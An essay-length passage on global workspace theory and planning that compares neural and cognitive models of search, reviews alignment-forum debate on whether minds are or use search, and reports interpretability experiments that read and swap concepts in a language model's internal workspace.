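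The planning network also has no global workspace. Its planning and evaluation systems exchange specific signals, and no central channel broadcasts one content to many specialists. Of this research group's models, it comes closest to general-purpose search, and it predates their workspace model. Dehaene and colleagues did suggest a way to combine the two, in which workspace neurons would form nested, specialised circuits like the levels of the planning network. Such a workspace could search, but its ability to do so would come from the added circuits rather than from broadcast.

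An even earlier model from the same group simulated a card-sorting test in which the correct rule changes without notice. Groups of neurons, each representing one rule, became active one at a time at random until the network received a reward. The researchers then added a loop that let the network evaluate an intended action internally, by comparing it with memories of past results before acting. This sped up learning, but Changeux and Dehaene call the network's mental experiments "rather simple minded", and it had only a few ready-made rules to choose from.

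### Solving a puzzle without weighing options

The 2013 device by Zylberberg and colleagues solves a very similar puzzle in a completely different way. It runs the same production cycle as the human Turing machine. Its task is a restricted version of the "blocks world" problem from AI research. Coloured blocks stand in up to three columns, and the device must stack them all in one target column in a given order, moving only the top block of a column at a time. Zylberberg and colleagues note that this task is equivalent to the Tower of London.

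Suppose the goal is red at the bottom, then green, then blue. The target column currently has blue on red, the green block is alone in a second column, and the third is empty. The device compares the target column with the goal from the bottom up. Red matches, but blue is where green should be. The device moves the blue block to the empty column, searches for green, moves the green block onto the red one and starts comparing again. It then finds that blue is missing, moves the blue block onto the green one and stops.

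The device never searches among alternative plans. Its "search" for green only finds where the green block is. The researchers set its connections by hand, which fixed the order of operations in advance, and they say they were studying how neurons might run a program that a brain has already learned. They contrast this with the 1997 network, where the estimated distance to the goal controlled which operation came next.

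The device meets the definition of general-purpose search about as well as the Tower of London network does, since both accept any goal of a certain type and return moves that achieve it. It does much worse on the five-part test because it has no candidates to compare and its only evaluation is a check for a match. It is like someone who can solve any scrambled Rubik's cube by following a memorised method, without doing the search that was needed to work out that method.

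The device also shows how much work a serial system needs to retain its goal. Zylberberg and colleagues first demonstrated its principles with counting. Temporarily strengthened connections store both the current number and the stopping number. These connections fade within a few hundred milliseconds, so the network has to use one operation in every round to refresh the stopping number. Counting from 2 to 6 takes four rounds of five operations each and a final operation to stop, or 21 in all. Zylberberg and colleagues expect the brain to take about 100 to 250 milliseconds per operation, so this count would take about two to five seconds.

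### A robot that rehearses its actions

Only one of the four models has a global workspace and also evaluates actions before taking them. *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan, 2006) describes this model, in which a network of almost 40,000 artificial neurons controls a simulated robot. The robot stands among a green, a red and a blue cylinder, and its camera shows only the one in front of it.

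The components are modelled on different brain areas. Motor areas propose actions, and association areas predict what the robot would see after each one. A component modelled on the amygdala, which is involved in learning about threats and rewards, evaluates the predicted view. Another, modelled on the basal ganglia, selects the most promising action but blocks it until the action's score is high enough.

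Shanahan reports a typical run, with time measured in cycles of the program:

| Cycle | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The green cylinder comes into view |
| 4 | One motor area proposes turning right and another turning left; turning right has the higher score, but the robot does not move yet |
| 7–8 | The workspace broadcasts the green cylinder, and an association area predicts that turning right would bring the red one into view |
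| 11–13 | The evaluation of red is negative, so the score for turning right falls and turning left takes the lead |
| 14–16 | The workspace broadcasts the green cylinder again |
| 20–22 | The predicted view is now the blue cylinder, whose evaluation is positive, so the score for turning left rises |
| 23 | The robot turns left |

A robot with only reflexes would have turned right at once. This one took 23 cycles, or about 17 seconds on Shanahan's computer, and made a better choice.

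The robot's goal is in the evaluating component, which learned from a training script that red is bad and blue is good. Retraining that component alone to prefer red would make the robot turn right, so the goal is separate from the rest of the system, although a new instruction alone can't change it. The robot keeps only a limited record of its search. The score of a rejected action stays low for a while, and a buffer keeps the real view so that rehearsal can start again from it, but the robot can't return to a promising point partway through an imagined sequence. Shanahan describes this as "a very crude form of backtracking" and says that the system ignores large parts of the space of possible plans.

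The workspace carries information between the processes that propose, predict and evaluate, but does none of that work itself. Shanahan compares it to the infrastructure of a communications network and warns against treating it as a unit that stores or processes information. A predicted view enters the workspace and returns to the association areas, which can then predict the result of a further action. Without this loop, the robot could imagine only one step ahead.

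The four models compare as follows.

| | Stroop network (1998) | Tower of London network (1997) | Blocks-world device (2013) | Rehearsing robot (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Outside, in the researchers' choice of what to reward | Target arrangement, given as input | Target arrangement, held in memory | Learned likes and dislikes |
| Candidates | Workspace, partly at random | Plan and operation units | None | Motor areas |
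| Evaluation | Outside, after a real response | Internal estimate of distance to the goal | Check for a match | Amygdala-like component |
| Record | Weakened connections | Stored arrangements | Current place in the program | Lowered scores and a stored view |
| Range of goals | A few ways of naming colours | Arrangements of three beads | Orders of blocks in one column | Preferred views of three cylinders |
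| Global workspace | Yes | No | No separate one | Yes |

No model meets the requirement of serving a wide range of goals. This could be because researchers build small models to make one mechanism clear, so it doesn't show that a workspace could never serve a wide range. Where the other parts of the search process take place is more informative. The Stroop network is the only model whose candidates come from the workspace, and no model evaluates candidates there.

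### The cost of examining plans one at a time

Small puzzles hide a difficulty that affects any search through a serial channel. Suppose the woman has to choose a weekend, a destination, a train and a hotel, with three options at each step. There are three possible weekends, nine combinations of weekend and destination, 27 with a train and 81 complete plans. If she examined every partial and complete plan, she would have to consider:

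> 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 positions

If each position takes 100 milliseconds, near the fast end of the estimates for a single mental operation, she needs 12 seconds. If it takes 500 milliseconds, closer to the estimates for a central decision in dual-task experiments, she needs a minute. Both totals are probably too low, because she may need separate operations to bring a position to mind, judge it and store the result. With three operations per position, the total would be between 36 seconds and three minutes.

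Planning a holiday this way would take a few minutes, but the time needed grows very quickly with more options and steps. With ten options at each of six steps, there are 1,111,110 positions, which would take between 31 hours and more than six days of uninterrupted thought. People make plans of this size during a walk to work, so they can't be examining every position.

Most options must therefore be rejected without passing through the channel. The channel could reject some of them in groups, for example by rejecting a weekend and with it every plan for that weekend. But doing this safely requires an estimate of how good those plans would be, and the estimate has to come from something other than sending each plan through the channel.

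The next table shows how much different shortcuts would save in the example with 120 positions.

| Shortcut | Positions examined | Time at 100–500 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 12–60 s |
| Only two of the three options come to mind at each step | 30 | 3–15 s |
| Five complete plans come to mind, each with four steps | 20 | 2–10 s |
| She picks the best option at each step and never goes back | 12 | 1.2–6 s |

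Never going back is the fastest method, but it can fail badly. The cheapest weekend may be the one when no trains are running.

One general way to get useful estimates is to ignore most of a problem's constraints and solve the easier problem that remains, as johnswentworth explains. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, and the length of that line is a rough guide to which turns to try first in the real maze. The shopper who checks her calendar before choosing a shop uses the same method.

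Such rules of thumb depend more on a person's surroundings than on her current goal. If she has little free time, looking for a slot is a good first step in planning a meeting, a holiday or a visit to the gym. This matters for generality because a search process that needed new rules of thumb for every goal would be hard to retarget. Stored solutions save work in much the same way. The woman already knows how to get from home to the station, and can reuse that part of the plan whatever her destination.

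Leon Lang, commenting on the essay, asked whether this only moves the problem, since something still has to search the options for those that satisfy a constraint. johnswentworth agreed that people may guess and check, but argued that this works only for small problems, so most of the work is reducing a large problem to small ones. A serial channel could handle the small problems, since going through three free weekends one by one takes a second or two at most.

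There is evidence that people reduce problems in this way. In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues (2016) recorded people's brain activity while they planned journeys through an imaginary underground system. People planned by lines and changes of line instead of individual stations, so that a journey of 14 stops on three lines becomes a plan with three parts. Activity in areas towards the back of the frontal lobes increased with the number of parts in the plan or, more exactly, with how demanding the plan was to represent in this form.

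Learned habits can also prune the search. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a network that can pause to simulate a sequence of actions before it moves. It samples these sequences from its own policy, the tendencies to act that it has already learned, so unlikely actions rarely come up and a few simulated sequences can be enough. The network also learns when planning is worth the time.

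The woman would not notice most of this pruning. She is aware of only the two or three options that reach her workspace, and it seems to her that she thought of them and chose between them. If most of the work went into excluding hundreds of others, the reasoner she is aware of did only the last and easiest part of the search.

### Being a search or using one

AI alignment researchers distinguish between a system that is a search and one that uses search as a subroutine. In the first, a single procedure looks for ways to achieve one overall goal, and its results determine everything the system does. In the second, other components call the search when it is needed. They choose the problem, describe it in a form the search can handle, and decide what to do with the answer.

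A new goal redirects all the behaviour of a system that is itself a search, but in a system that only uses search, it changes the answer to one request, and the same components as before then make the next request. A search also has to solve smaller problems of its own, such as reaching Sacramento on the way to Seattle, so a lasting change requires replacing the outermost goal and leaving the smaller ones free to vary.

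A system that is itself a search process may also be harder to give a new goal than one that uses search as a subroutine. If the system has only ever had one goal, evolution or training could have filled it with shortcuts that work only for that goal and would be useless or harmful if the goal changed. A search subroutine has to handle whatever problems the other components send it, so it is under more pressure to be general.

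Several models use search as a subroutine. The Tower of London network generates tentative moves only when no direct move is available. Shanahan's robot has a complete set of reflexes, and rehearsal only raises or lowers the scores of the candidate actions that the reflexes generate. In Jensen and colleagues' network, planning is one of the available actions.

People seem to work like this too. The woman could plan a colleague's holiday as carefully as her own and still worry about her sister afterwards. Whatever part of her searches for plans has a current goal that is distinct from what she wants from life, and something else determines which problem she takes up next. Alignment researchers disagree about what would happen if someone could permanently set the goal of a person's search process. Some expect the person would pursue that goal single-mindedly. Others doubt that anyone could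 isolate such a process, because they think human skills are closely tied to particular activities.

In felt cognitive unity, one reasoner seems to both choose problems and solve them. If people use search as a subroutine, different components do the choosing and the solving. The workspace could pass the problem to the search process and return the plan, making both seem to come from the same thinker.

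### Whether brains search at all

All this assumes that brains find plans by comparing possibilities, which some researchers doubt, partly on grounds of efficiency. A system that picks the best of ten plans still needs at least one good plan among them, so most of the intelligence may lie in whatever produced the ten. But even a little comparison can help a great deal. If each of the ten plans independently has a 20 per cent chance of being good, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one is good. The benefit depends on recognising the good plan and on having a source of plans that is right reasonably often.

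The question is also open for artificial systems. According to johnswentworth, training tends to favour compact solutions, and one search procedure that can handle many problems, including its own subproblems, is more compact than a separate method for each. Thane Ruthenis commented that agents often face situations too new for any memorised response, which favours general search more directly. Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, replied that current training methods don't favour compactness in the required sense, and that a search that calls itself helps mainly in networks with feedback loops. Brains have many feedback loops, so the second objection applies less to them, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence from brains.

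Some neuroscientists think the brain may settle on a whole plan at once. The model in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* assumes that a set of neurons can represent every step of a plan at the same time. An upper level represents abstract steps, such as going to a particular place, a lower level represents the movements that carry them out, and signals pass between the levels in both directions. A theory announced by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, builds on observations that different groups of neurons in mice represent different future steps simultaneously. It combines this simultaneous representation with attractor dynamics, the tendency of a network to settle into one of several stable patterns, and the combination can solve planning problems.

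The four-step trip shows why this could take so much less computation. A network could have four sets of neurons, one for each step, with three groups in each set. All 12 groups would be active together, so the network wouldn't have to examine 120 positions in turn. Connections would let each weekend support the trains that run on it and each destination support its own hotels, while the goal would support cheap options. Activity would then shift until only one group in each set was still active, and those four groups would be the plan.

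Such a network could count as general-purpose search under the original definition if it accepted a wide enough range of goals. It would fit the five-part test poorly, because it would have no separate candidates to evaluate and no need for a record of failures. Its planning would also be parallel. The workspace might receive only the finished plan, in which case we could infer little from the serial character of conscious thought about how the network made the plan.

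Jensen and colleagues point out that people spend a long time thinking about possible futures when they face something new, and the Tower of London network matched human solution times by using trial and error. Both facts are easier to explain if people compare at least some options in sequence. But a settling network can also take longer on harder problems, so long thinking times don't show which process people use. Recording the brain while someone plans would give more direct evidence. If people step through options, traces of rejected plans should appear one after another, whereas a network that settles on a whole plan should show later steps taking shape before the earlier ones are final.

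## How the workspace could coordinate specialists without searching

Something in the brain has to generate and evaluate options, whether the brain compares plans one at a time or settles on a whole plan at once. In Shanahan's robot, which had a workspace and rehearsed actions before taking them, components outside the workspace did both jobs. On the coordination reading of global workspace theory, specialists in the human brain also generate the options, evaluate them and select one, while the workspace only determines which of their results all the others receive next.

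This reading can account for every step of the woman's planning. A specialist that deals with prices produces "Friday is expensive". The workspace broadcasts this, and a specialist that tracks her calendar produces "Saturday is free". A third retrieves the memory that her sister works on Saturdays. Eventually a specialist that selects actions settles on Sunday. The workspace holds no lasting goal and compares nothing. She is aware of the results in sequence, so it seems to her that one reasoner produced them all.

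A mind built this way could handle a very wide range of problems even though no single part could. It would also be easy to extend, since a new specialist would only need a connection to the workspace to be useful to all the others.

### Finding relevant knowledge

Shanahan and Baars (2005) give the most developed argument for this division of labour in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*. They address a difficulty that the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought put the most interesting kinds of thinking beyond the reach of present-day cognitive science. Almost anything a person knows could be relevant to a new problem, but she can't check all of it to find out what is.

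Dennett illustrated the difficulty with a robot that has to fetch an object from a room where a bomb is about to explode. The object and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first version pulls the wagon out without inferring that the bomb will come too. The second tries to work out every consequence of its actions. It deduces that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off as it starts to prove how many times the wheels will turn. The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it uses up its time listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

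Shanahan and Baars reply that the robot is badly designed, because it examines the possibilities one by one. A computer that keeps a million items in a sorted tree can find any one of them in about 20 steps, so the number of items isn't the obstacle. Brains don't use sorted trees, but they run a huge number of processes at once.

Shanahan and Baars therefore have each specialist determine its own relevance. Their example is a person who sees an elephant in an inkblot. In a workspace architecture, a specialist that is always checking for elephant shapes responds as soon as one appears. Its response is strong, so it wins access to the workspace, and every other specialist receives "elephant". No process has to go through the thousands of things the blot doesn't resemble, as a central process might by checking for a face, then a butterfly, and so on.

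They extend the argument to reasoning by analogy, where the useful knowledge may come from a different subject. A person first retrieves a promising comparison from memory, then maps its parts onto the problem. In one computer model, MAC/FAC, a separate matcher compares the problem with each stored case. All the matchers run in parallel, so with enough hardware, matching a million cases takes no longer than matching ten.

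Another model, LISA, fits human behaviour better and is also closer to a workspace. It retrieves in parallel but maps one proposition at a time. Its competitors form more possible matches at once than human working memory could plausibly hold. LISA also reproduces people's trouble with unnatural analogies and their sensitivity to the order in which they consider an analogy's parts.

LISA's serial stage, mapping, complicates the view that the workspace coordinates specialists without searching. Mapping evaluates how well a candidate fits, and LISA does this on the contents of working memory, which Shanahan and Baars equate with the workspace. A defender of the view can answer that a specialist does the mapping and the workspace only supplies the propositions. The models don't settle this, because nobody built them to distinguish between these two possibilities.

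The argument also leaves part of the relevance problem unsolved. Each specialist has to detect when its information is relevant to the current content, and sometimes the connection is not apparent on the surface. Shanahan and Baars point out that people miss such connections too. Specialists must also rate their relevance on a common scale, or a specialist that always gave itself high ratings would win every time. Some process then has to choose among the ratings, ideally without examining them one by one.

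### A tournament among processors

In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum (2024) specify how such a choice could work. They describe the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model inspired by Baars's theory but not intended as a model of the brain. It has about 16.8 million processors and a short-term memory that holds one item. Each processor submits a short message with a number attached, positive for good news and negative for bad. The size of the number, called its *intensity*, reflects the importance the processor assigns to the message.

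The messages compete in pairs, as in a tennis tournament, but each message's chance of winning is proportional to its intensity. The winner carries the combined intensity of both messages into the next round. Four contents from the woman's walk, with made-up intensities, serve as an example. In the first round, fares compete with the clock strokes, and the worry about her sister competes with a shop sign.

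| Content | Intensity | Chance of winning first match | Chance of then winning the final | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train fares | 6 | 6/8 | 8/12 | 1/2 |
| Clock strokes | 2 | 2/8 | 8/12 | 1/6 |
| Worry about her sister | 3 | 3/4 | 4/12 | 1/4 |
| Shop sign | 1 | 1/4 | 4/12 | 1/12 |

The intensities add up to 12, and each content's overall chance of winning equals its share of that total. Blum and Blum prove that this always holds, wherever the processors sit in the tournament, provided that winners carry the combined intensity forward. If winners kept only their own intensity, the fares' chance would be between 52 and 60 per cent, depending on which content they competed against first.

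The random draw also lets a message win when its rival is slightly stronger. If two messages had intensities of 1,024 and 1,025 and the stronger one always won, the machine would never attend to the weaker one. With a random draw, each wins about half the time.

The full tournament has 24 rounds. At ten rounds a second, a message would take 2.4 seconds to reach the top, or 0.8 seconds if eight messages competed in each match. Both are slower than ignition in the human brain, which takes a few hundred milliseconds. But a new tournament starts with every round, so a winner still arrives every tenth of a second. All the processors receive it one step later, along with the total intensity of everything submitted, which each processor can use to compare its own message with the average.

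The processors, rather than the tournament, check whether a message would help to achieve a goal. In Blum and Blum's example, someone meets an acquaintance at a party and can't recall her name. One processor submits "What's her name?", which wins the tournament and is broadcast to all the others. Another retrieves the fact that they met in a neuroscience class, and the broadcast of that fact leads a third to retrieve her interest in consciousness. A fourth wrongly suggests that her name begins with S. Later messages suggest T and finally, with great certainty, "Tina". A learning algorithm then lowers the importance that the mistaken processor gives to such messages and raises it for the processor that suggested T. This is one way to correct specialists that give their own messages too much importance.

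### Solving problems without an executive

The machine has no central executive. Blum and Blum argue that an executive would have to identify which processors had the expertise, time and inclination to deal with each new problem, and that Baars does not explain how it could. Instead, a processor with a problem can announce it to all the processors. It has a good chance of succeeding if it submits the problem with an intensity equal to the current total. In the example, that would be 12 against 12, an even chance of winning.

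*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness and Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), an earlier paper by Blum and Blum, presents this as a difference from Baars, who "has a central executive". The contrast seems overstated, since Baars's 1988 book has no executive that assigns problems, and he and Shanahan write that a workspace architecture gives no central process special powers.

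A single channel also needs far less wiring than direct connections between all processors, which by Blum and Blum's count would take 2⁴⁸ links, about 280 trillion. Their machine starts with no direct links. One forms when two processors win in immediate succession, and the two can later communicate without the workspace. Someone learning to ride a bicycle therefore depends on the broadcast at first and hardly at all later. As the coordination reading would suggest, the workspace brings together specialists that can help each other but aren't yet linked.

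The machine does less to explain unity. Blum and Blum adopt as an axiom that the machine has a unitary experience when all processors receive a message simultaneously. Their later theorem about unitary experience relies on this axiom, so the model can't serve as evidence that broadcasting produces unity. The axiom also concerns the unity of an experience, not the impression of a single reasoner. For a thought to seem like the machine's own, they further require a model of the world in which the machine has labelled the thought as its own. Dehaene, Graziano and Byrnes also add some form of self-representation.

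### Decisions behind the scenes

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts global broadcasting but gives the workspace an even smaller part in thinking. In *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking* (2015), he argues that the brain can broadcast only contents with a sensory component, such as images and inner speech. It can broadcast abstract concepts too if it binds them into an image, so a person can imagine a palm tree on a golden beach rather than just coloured shapes. But in his view, judgements, decisions, goals and intentions never enter the workspace. They work unconsciously, determining which sentence a person says to herself next or where her attention goes.

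When the woman thinks "I'll go on Sunday", then, the workspace contains the sound of the sentence but not the decision. She takes the sentence to be her decision, much as she would interpret it if a friend said it. In Ayan's interview with him, *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, Carruthers says people don't notice this because the faculty that interprets minds relies on the assumption that everyone knows their own thoughts directly. Checking that assumption each time would make understanding other people far too slow. Applied to oneself, the same shortcut creates an "illusion of immediacy". If he is right, people feel like the authors of their decisions because they rely on this assumption when they interpret their inner speech.

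As support, Carruthers cites evidence that people readily invent facts or memories without realising it, and that autism and schizophrenia affect insight into both one's own mind and other people's. This is good evidence that people interpret themselves, but it doesn't show that no judgement is ever broadcast. Wu, in *Being in the Workspace, from a Neural Point of View*, notes how far the theory departs from the natural view that explicit reasoning operates directly on beliefs. Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, argues that Carruthers has not established that humans never consciously decide to act.

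Introspective counterexamples have little effect on the theory. One reader told Carruthers that he had no mental images except words, yet could tell thinking of one dragon from thinking of another. Carruthers replied that the reader probably had faint images that didn't seem worth reporting. That may be true, but if unreported images can always explain away a counterexample, the theory needs evidence other than people's reports.

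Carruthers once summed up his position as "the conscious mind as marionette". In the interview, he says that people are not simply puppets, because conscious reflection affects what they do. The coordination reading requires only this more moderate view. A sentence in the workspace can change what many specialists do next without itself being a decision.

### Subagents that compete to be heard

Kaj Sotala, a writer on the forum LessWrong, combines workspace theory with Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a person as a set of parts with different aims. *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots* (Sotala, 2019) models these parts, or subagents, as rules that compete to change the contents of consciousness. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a default planning subagent that tries to find the best action and then take it.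 If such a subagent exists, the search for plans takes place inside a specialist, as the coordination reading implies.

In one of his examples, a person wonders whether to rely on a friend in a risky venture. One subagent supplies reasons in favour, because she needs allies, and another supplies reasons against, because betrayal would be terrible. She decides when the evidence that has passed through consciousness reaches a threshold. Adding numbers shows why the order of the evidence matters. Suppose there are two points in favour, worth +3 each, and two against, worth −4 each, and she decides as soon as the total reaches +5 or −5.

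| Order in which the points become conscious | Running total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Points in favour first | +3, +6 | She relies on the friend |
| Points against first | −4, −8 | She refuses |
| Alternating, starting in favour | +3, −1, +2, −2 | She remains undecided |

The workspace could therefore determine what a person decides without evaluating anything, because it controls which evidence arrives before the threshold is reached. Sotala suggests this is why inner conflicts can feel like a series of interruptions, with each side cutting in before the other can win. He says people can get past the conflict by committing to hear both sides before deciding. In the example, all four points add up to −2 in any order, which slightly favours refusing.

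The account also explains how a person could be unaware of a whole class of thoughts. Sotala quotes someone who, on a camping trip with half the food missing, decided to stop feeling upset and was proud of how well it worked. He later concluded that he had only stopped noticing his emotions. In Sotala's model, the relief rewarded whatever had kept the feeling out of consciousness, so the brain blocked such feelings more and more automatically. His impression of being a single, calm reasoner would then depend partly on some of his feelings never reaching the workspace.

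Sotala's evidence for the individual subagents comes largely from therapy and self-observation, and he labels some of his proposals as speculation. He also sees a difficulty in combining them with Dehaene's model. If each change in the contents of consciousness starts a new competition between rules, evidence can't build up over several thoughts. He therefore adds a second, slower process that accumulates evidence for actions. This process would make the decisions from outside the workspace.

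### Whether the whole cycle searches

A critic of the coordination reading can grant that the workspace has none of the abilities a search needs and still hold that it helps to search. The A* program finds a route by repeating a cycle of simple steps, though no single line of the program finds a route on its own. The brain's cycle of competition, broadcast and response might be a search in the same sense.

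*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) matches the global workspace with the working memory at the centre of the Common Model. The Common Model summarises what researchers who build computer models of thinking agree a human-like mind must contain. About every 50 milliseconds, a cycle selects a change to the contents of working memory. Planning results from a sequence of these cycles, without a separate planning module. Two systems that fit the Common Model, Soar and Sigma, treat a problem as a space of possible states. Working memory contains the current state, and each operation moves the system to another.

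Blum and Blum's machine can also find solutions by repetition. If it broadcasts "It's too hot: find a way to cool down", one processor may suggest going somewhere cool and another may suggest drinking water. The machine tries the suggestion that wins the tournament. If that fails, it broadcasts a request for another. All the processors store every broadcast, so they have a record of what the machine has already considered. The cycle as a whole therefore has a goal, candidates, a test and a memory, although the test requires acting in the real world.

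A defender of the coordination reading could accept all this and reply that it means the whole brain does the searching, which nobody disputed. The two sides still disagree about whether a plan advances only when the workspace takes another step. If a planning specialist develops the plan, it needs the broadcast to receive the problem and to deliver the answer, but not while it develops the plan.

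Researchers could test this by interrupting people partway through a puzzle with a rapid series of unrelated decisions. If the search runs through the workspace, a puzzle that normally takes ten seconds should take about 15 with a five-second interruption. If the plan advanced during the interruption, that would favour the coordination reading. If it made no progress, across many kinds of puzzle, that would favour the search cycle, provided that the interrupting task didn't need the same specialists as the puzzle. Otherwise, the planning specialist might simply have been busy.

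### Whether a broadcast goal redirects every specialist

Another reply is that the workspace supplies one essential part of a search, the goal. If "keep it under £100" reaches every specialist, the one that recalls hotels can favour cheap ones, and the one that reads shop signs can become more sensitive to the word "sale". Replacing the goal would then redirect the whole system, much as changing the destination redirects A*.

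The Conscious Turing Machine works partly this way. Each processor must devote some of its free time to whatever message it receives, and more if the message's intensity is high. A strongly negative message, such as one about pain or hunger, can make processors neglect essential tasks until the value becomes less negative. A single broadcast can therefore set all 16.8 million processors to work on one problem, although each must still determine what would help.

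But the contents of the workspace soon change. When the price of a hotel replaces "keep it under £100", the goal has to be stored either in the specialists or in a memory that keeps returning it to the workspace. Carruthers would add that the goal was never in the workspace. In his view, the woman only heard herself say the words, and unconscious goals made her say them. Even so, the sentence could influence every specialist that understood it, so his theory limits what a broadcast goal can be more than it limits the goal's effects.

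An experiment would have to distinguish a goal currently in the workspace from one a person merely has. Researchers could give people a new goal and measure how strongly their brains responded to images too faint to notice, some of which were useful for that goal. If responses to the useful images strengthened across unrelated specialists while people were thinking about the goal, and weakened when an unrelated thought took over, the workspace would be holding the goal for the whole system. If the effect lasted through the unrelated thought, the goal would be stored elsewhere and the workspace would only have delivered it, which would suit the coordination reading.

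### Whether people compare options in the workspace

People can also search on purpose. The woman can say to herself "Friday, Saturday or Sunday", consider what is wrong with each, and rule out two. She seems to be generating and evaluating candidates consciously, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that specialists do both unconsciously.

In *Why all conscious thinking is sensory based*, Carruthers proposes that people, and many other animals, rehearse possible actions in imagination and respond emotionally to the results. The woman pictures a crowded Friday train and feels reluctant, then pictures Sunday morning and feels better. The workspace broadcasts the pictures, and systems that evaluate whatever they receive produce the emotional responses. On this account, deliberate comparison is a series of broadcasts, each evaluated by a specialist.

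The account leaves open where the verdicts are compared. To prefer Sunday, the woman must compare her present feeling with the one she had about Friday. Sotala's slower process, which adds up evidence over several thoughts, could do this outside the workspace. Or the workspace may hold both options in a single combined content, as some estimates of working memory would allow, and the comparison may depend on holding them together there.

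Much therefore depends on when the brain ranks the options. Researchers could record brain activity while people considered three options in an order chosen by the experimenter, and try to infer how much they valued each one. If the ranking was present before people consciously considered any option, and the order made no difference to it, the list would be little more than a report of what specialists had worked out. If the values formed only as each option entered the workspace, the broadcast would be necessary for evaluation, though a specialist might still calculate the value. The coordination reading would have the most trouble explaining a preference that appeared only when two options were in the workspace together and that could not be predicted from any specialist's separate evaluations.

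## What artificial workspaces show

Researchers studying how a person's workspace handles a goal or an option have to infer its contents from noisy brain recordings. In an artificial network, they can read an item in the workspace directly, replace it with another and see which answers change. They have done this with language models, in which something like a workspace formed during training, and with small networks built around a workspace.

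### Reading words a model has not written

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, it stores its intermediate results as a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers each read the list and add to it in turn. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token is likely to come next.

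Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched the middle layers for contents that the model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. Their tool is called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. They calculated how a tiny change at a given layer would alter the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They then averaged the results over many positions in a thousand samples of text:

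> J(layer) = average of (change in the final layer, now or later ÷ small change at this layer)

To read a layer, they multiply its activity by this average and apply the model's usual last step, which gives a ranked list of the words the activity tends to make the model output.

Averaging across texts keeps patterns that make the model ready to output a word in general and discards those that lead to the word in one particular context. In a made-up example, pattern A raises the score of "basketball" by 0.3 in each of three texts, while pattern B raises it by 0.6 in one text and lowers it by 0.3 in the other two. B looks twice as strong as A in the text where it raises the score, but across all three texts A averages 0.3 and B averages 0.

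The lens gives one pattern per token at each layer, and the J-space consists of combinations of a few such patterns, usually no more than 25. In Sonnet 4.5, meaningful words appear between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from the last layers mainly predict the next token. Even in the middle layers, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

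The workspace often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think about citrus fruit while copying out a sentence about a painting, the lens picked up "orange". When they gave a larger model, Opus 4.5, the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens picked up 21, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49.

### Exchanging one content for another

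These readings could be a by-product of computation elsewhere in the model. To check, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for which the lens detected the unwritten word "spider". They swapped the strengths of the patterns for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activity as it was. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

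Exchanging the animals took effect earlier than exchanging the numbers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it retrieves the number of legs. If exchanging the animals had worked only because the pattern for "ant" already included a little of "6", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

The J-space also affects answers more than its size suggests. The researchers built a second representation of each unwritten concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space contents fixed, so most of the outside part's effect went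 through the J-space.

Broadcast requires that many operations can use the same content. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space while the model answered questions about the capital, the language and the continent, and each time it answered as if the country were China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the model's answer about the currency changed to the yuan. The full test used 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space beforehand, particularly numbers. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may capture them poorly.

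Other operations did not use the J-space even when it contained the relevant word. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
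| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Results from eight passages followed this pattern. It resembles the difference in people between deliberate and practised tasks, but the comparison could become circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model's task could be defined as "automatic" if it doesn't depend on the J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, whatever the experiments found.

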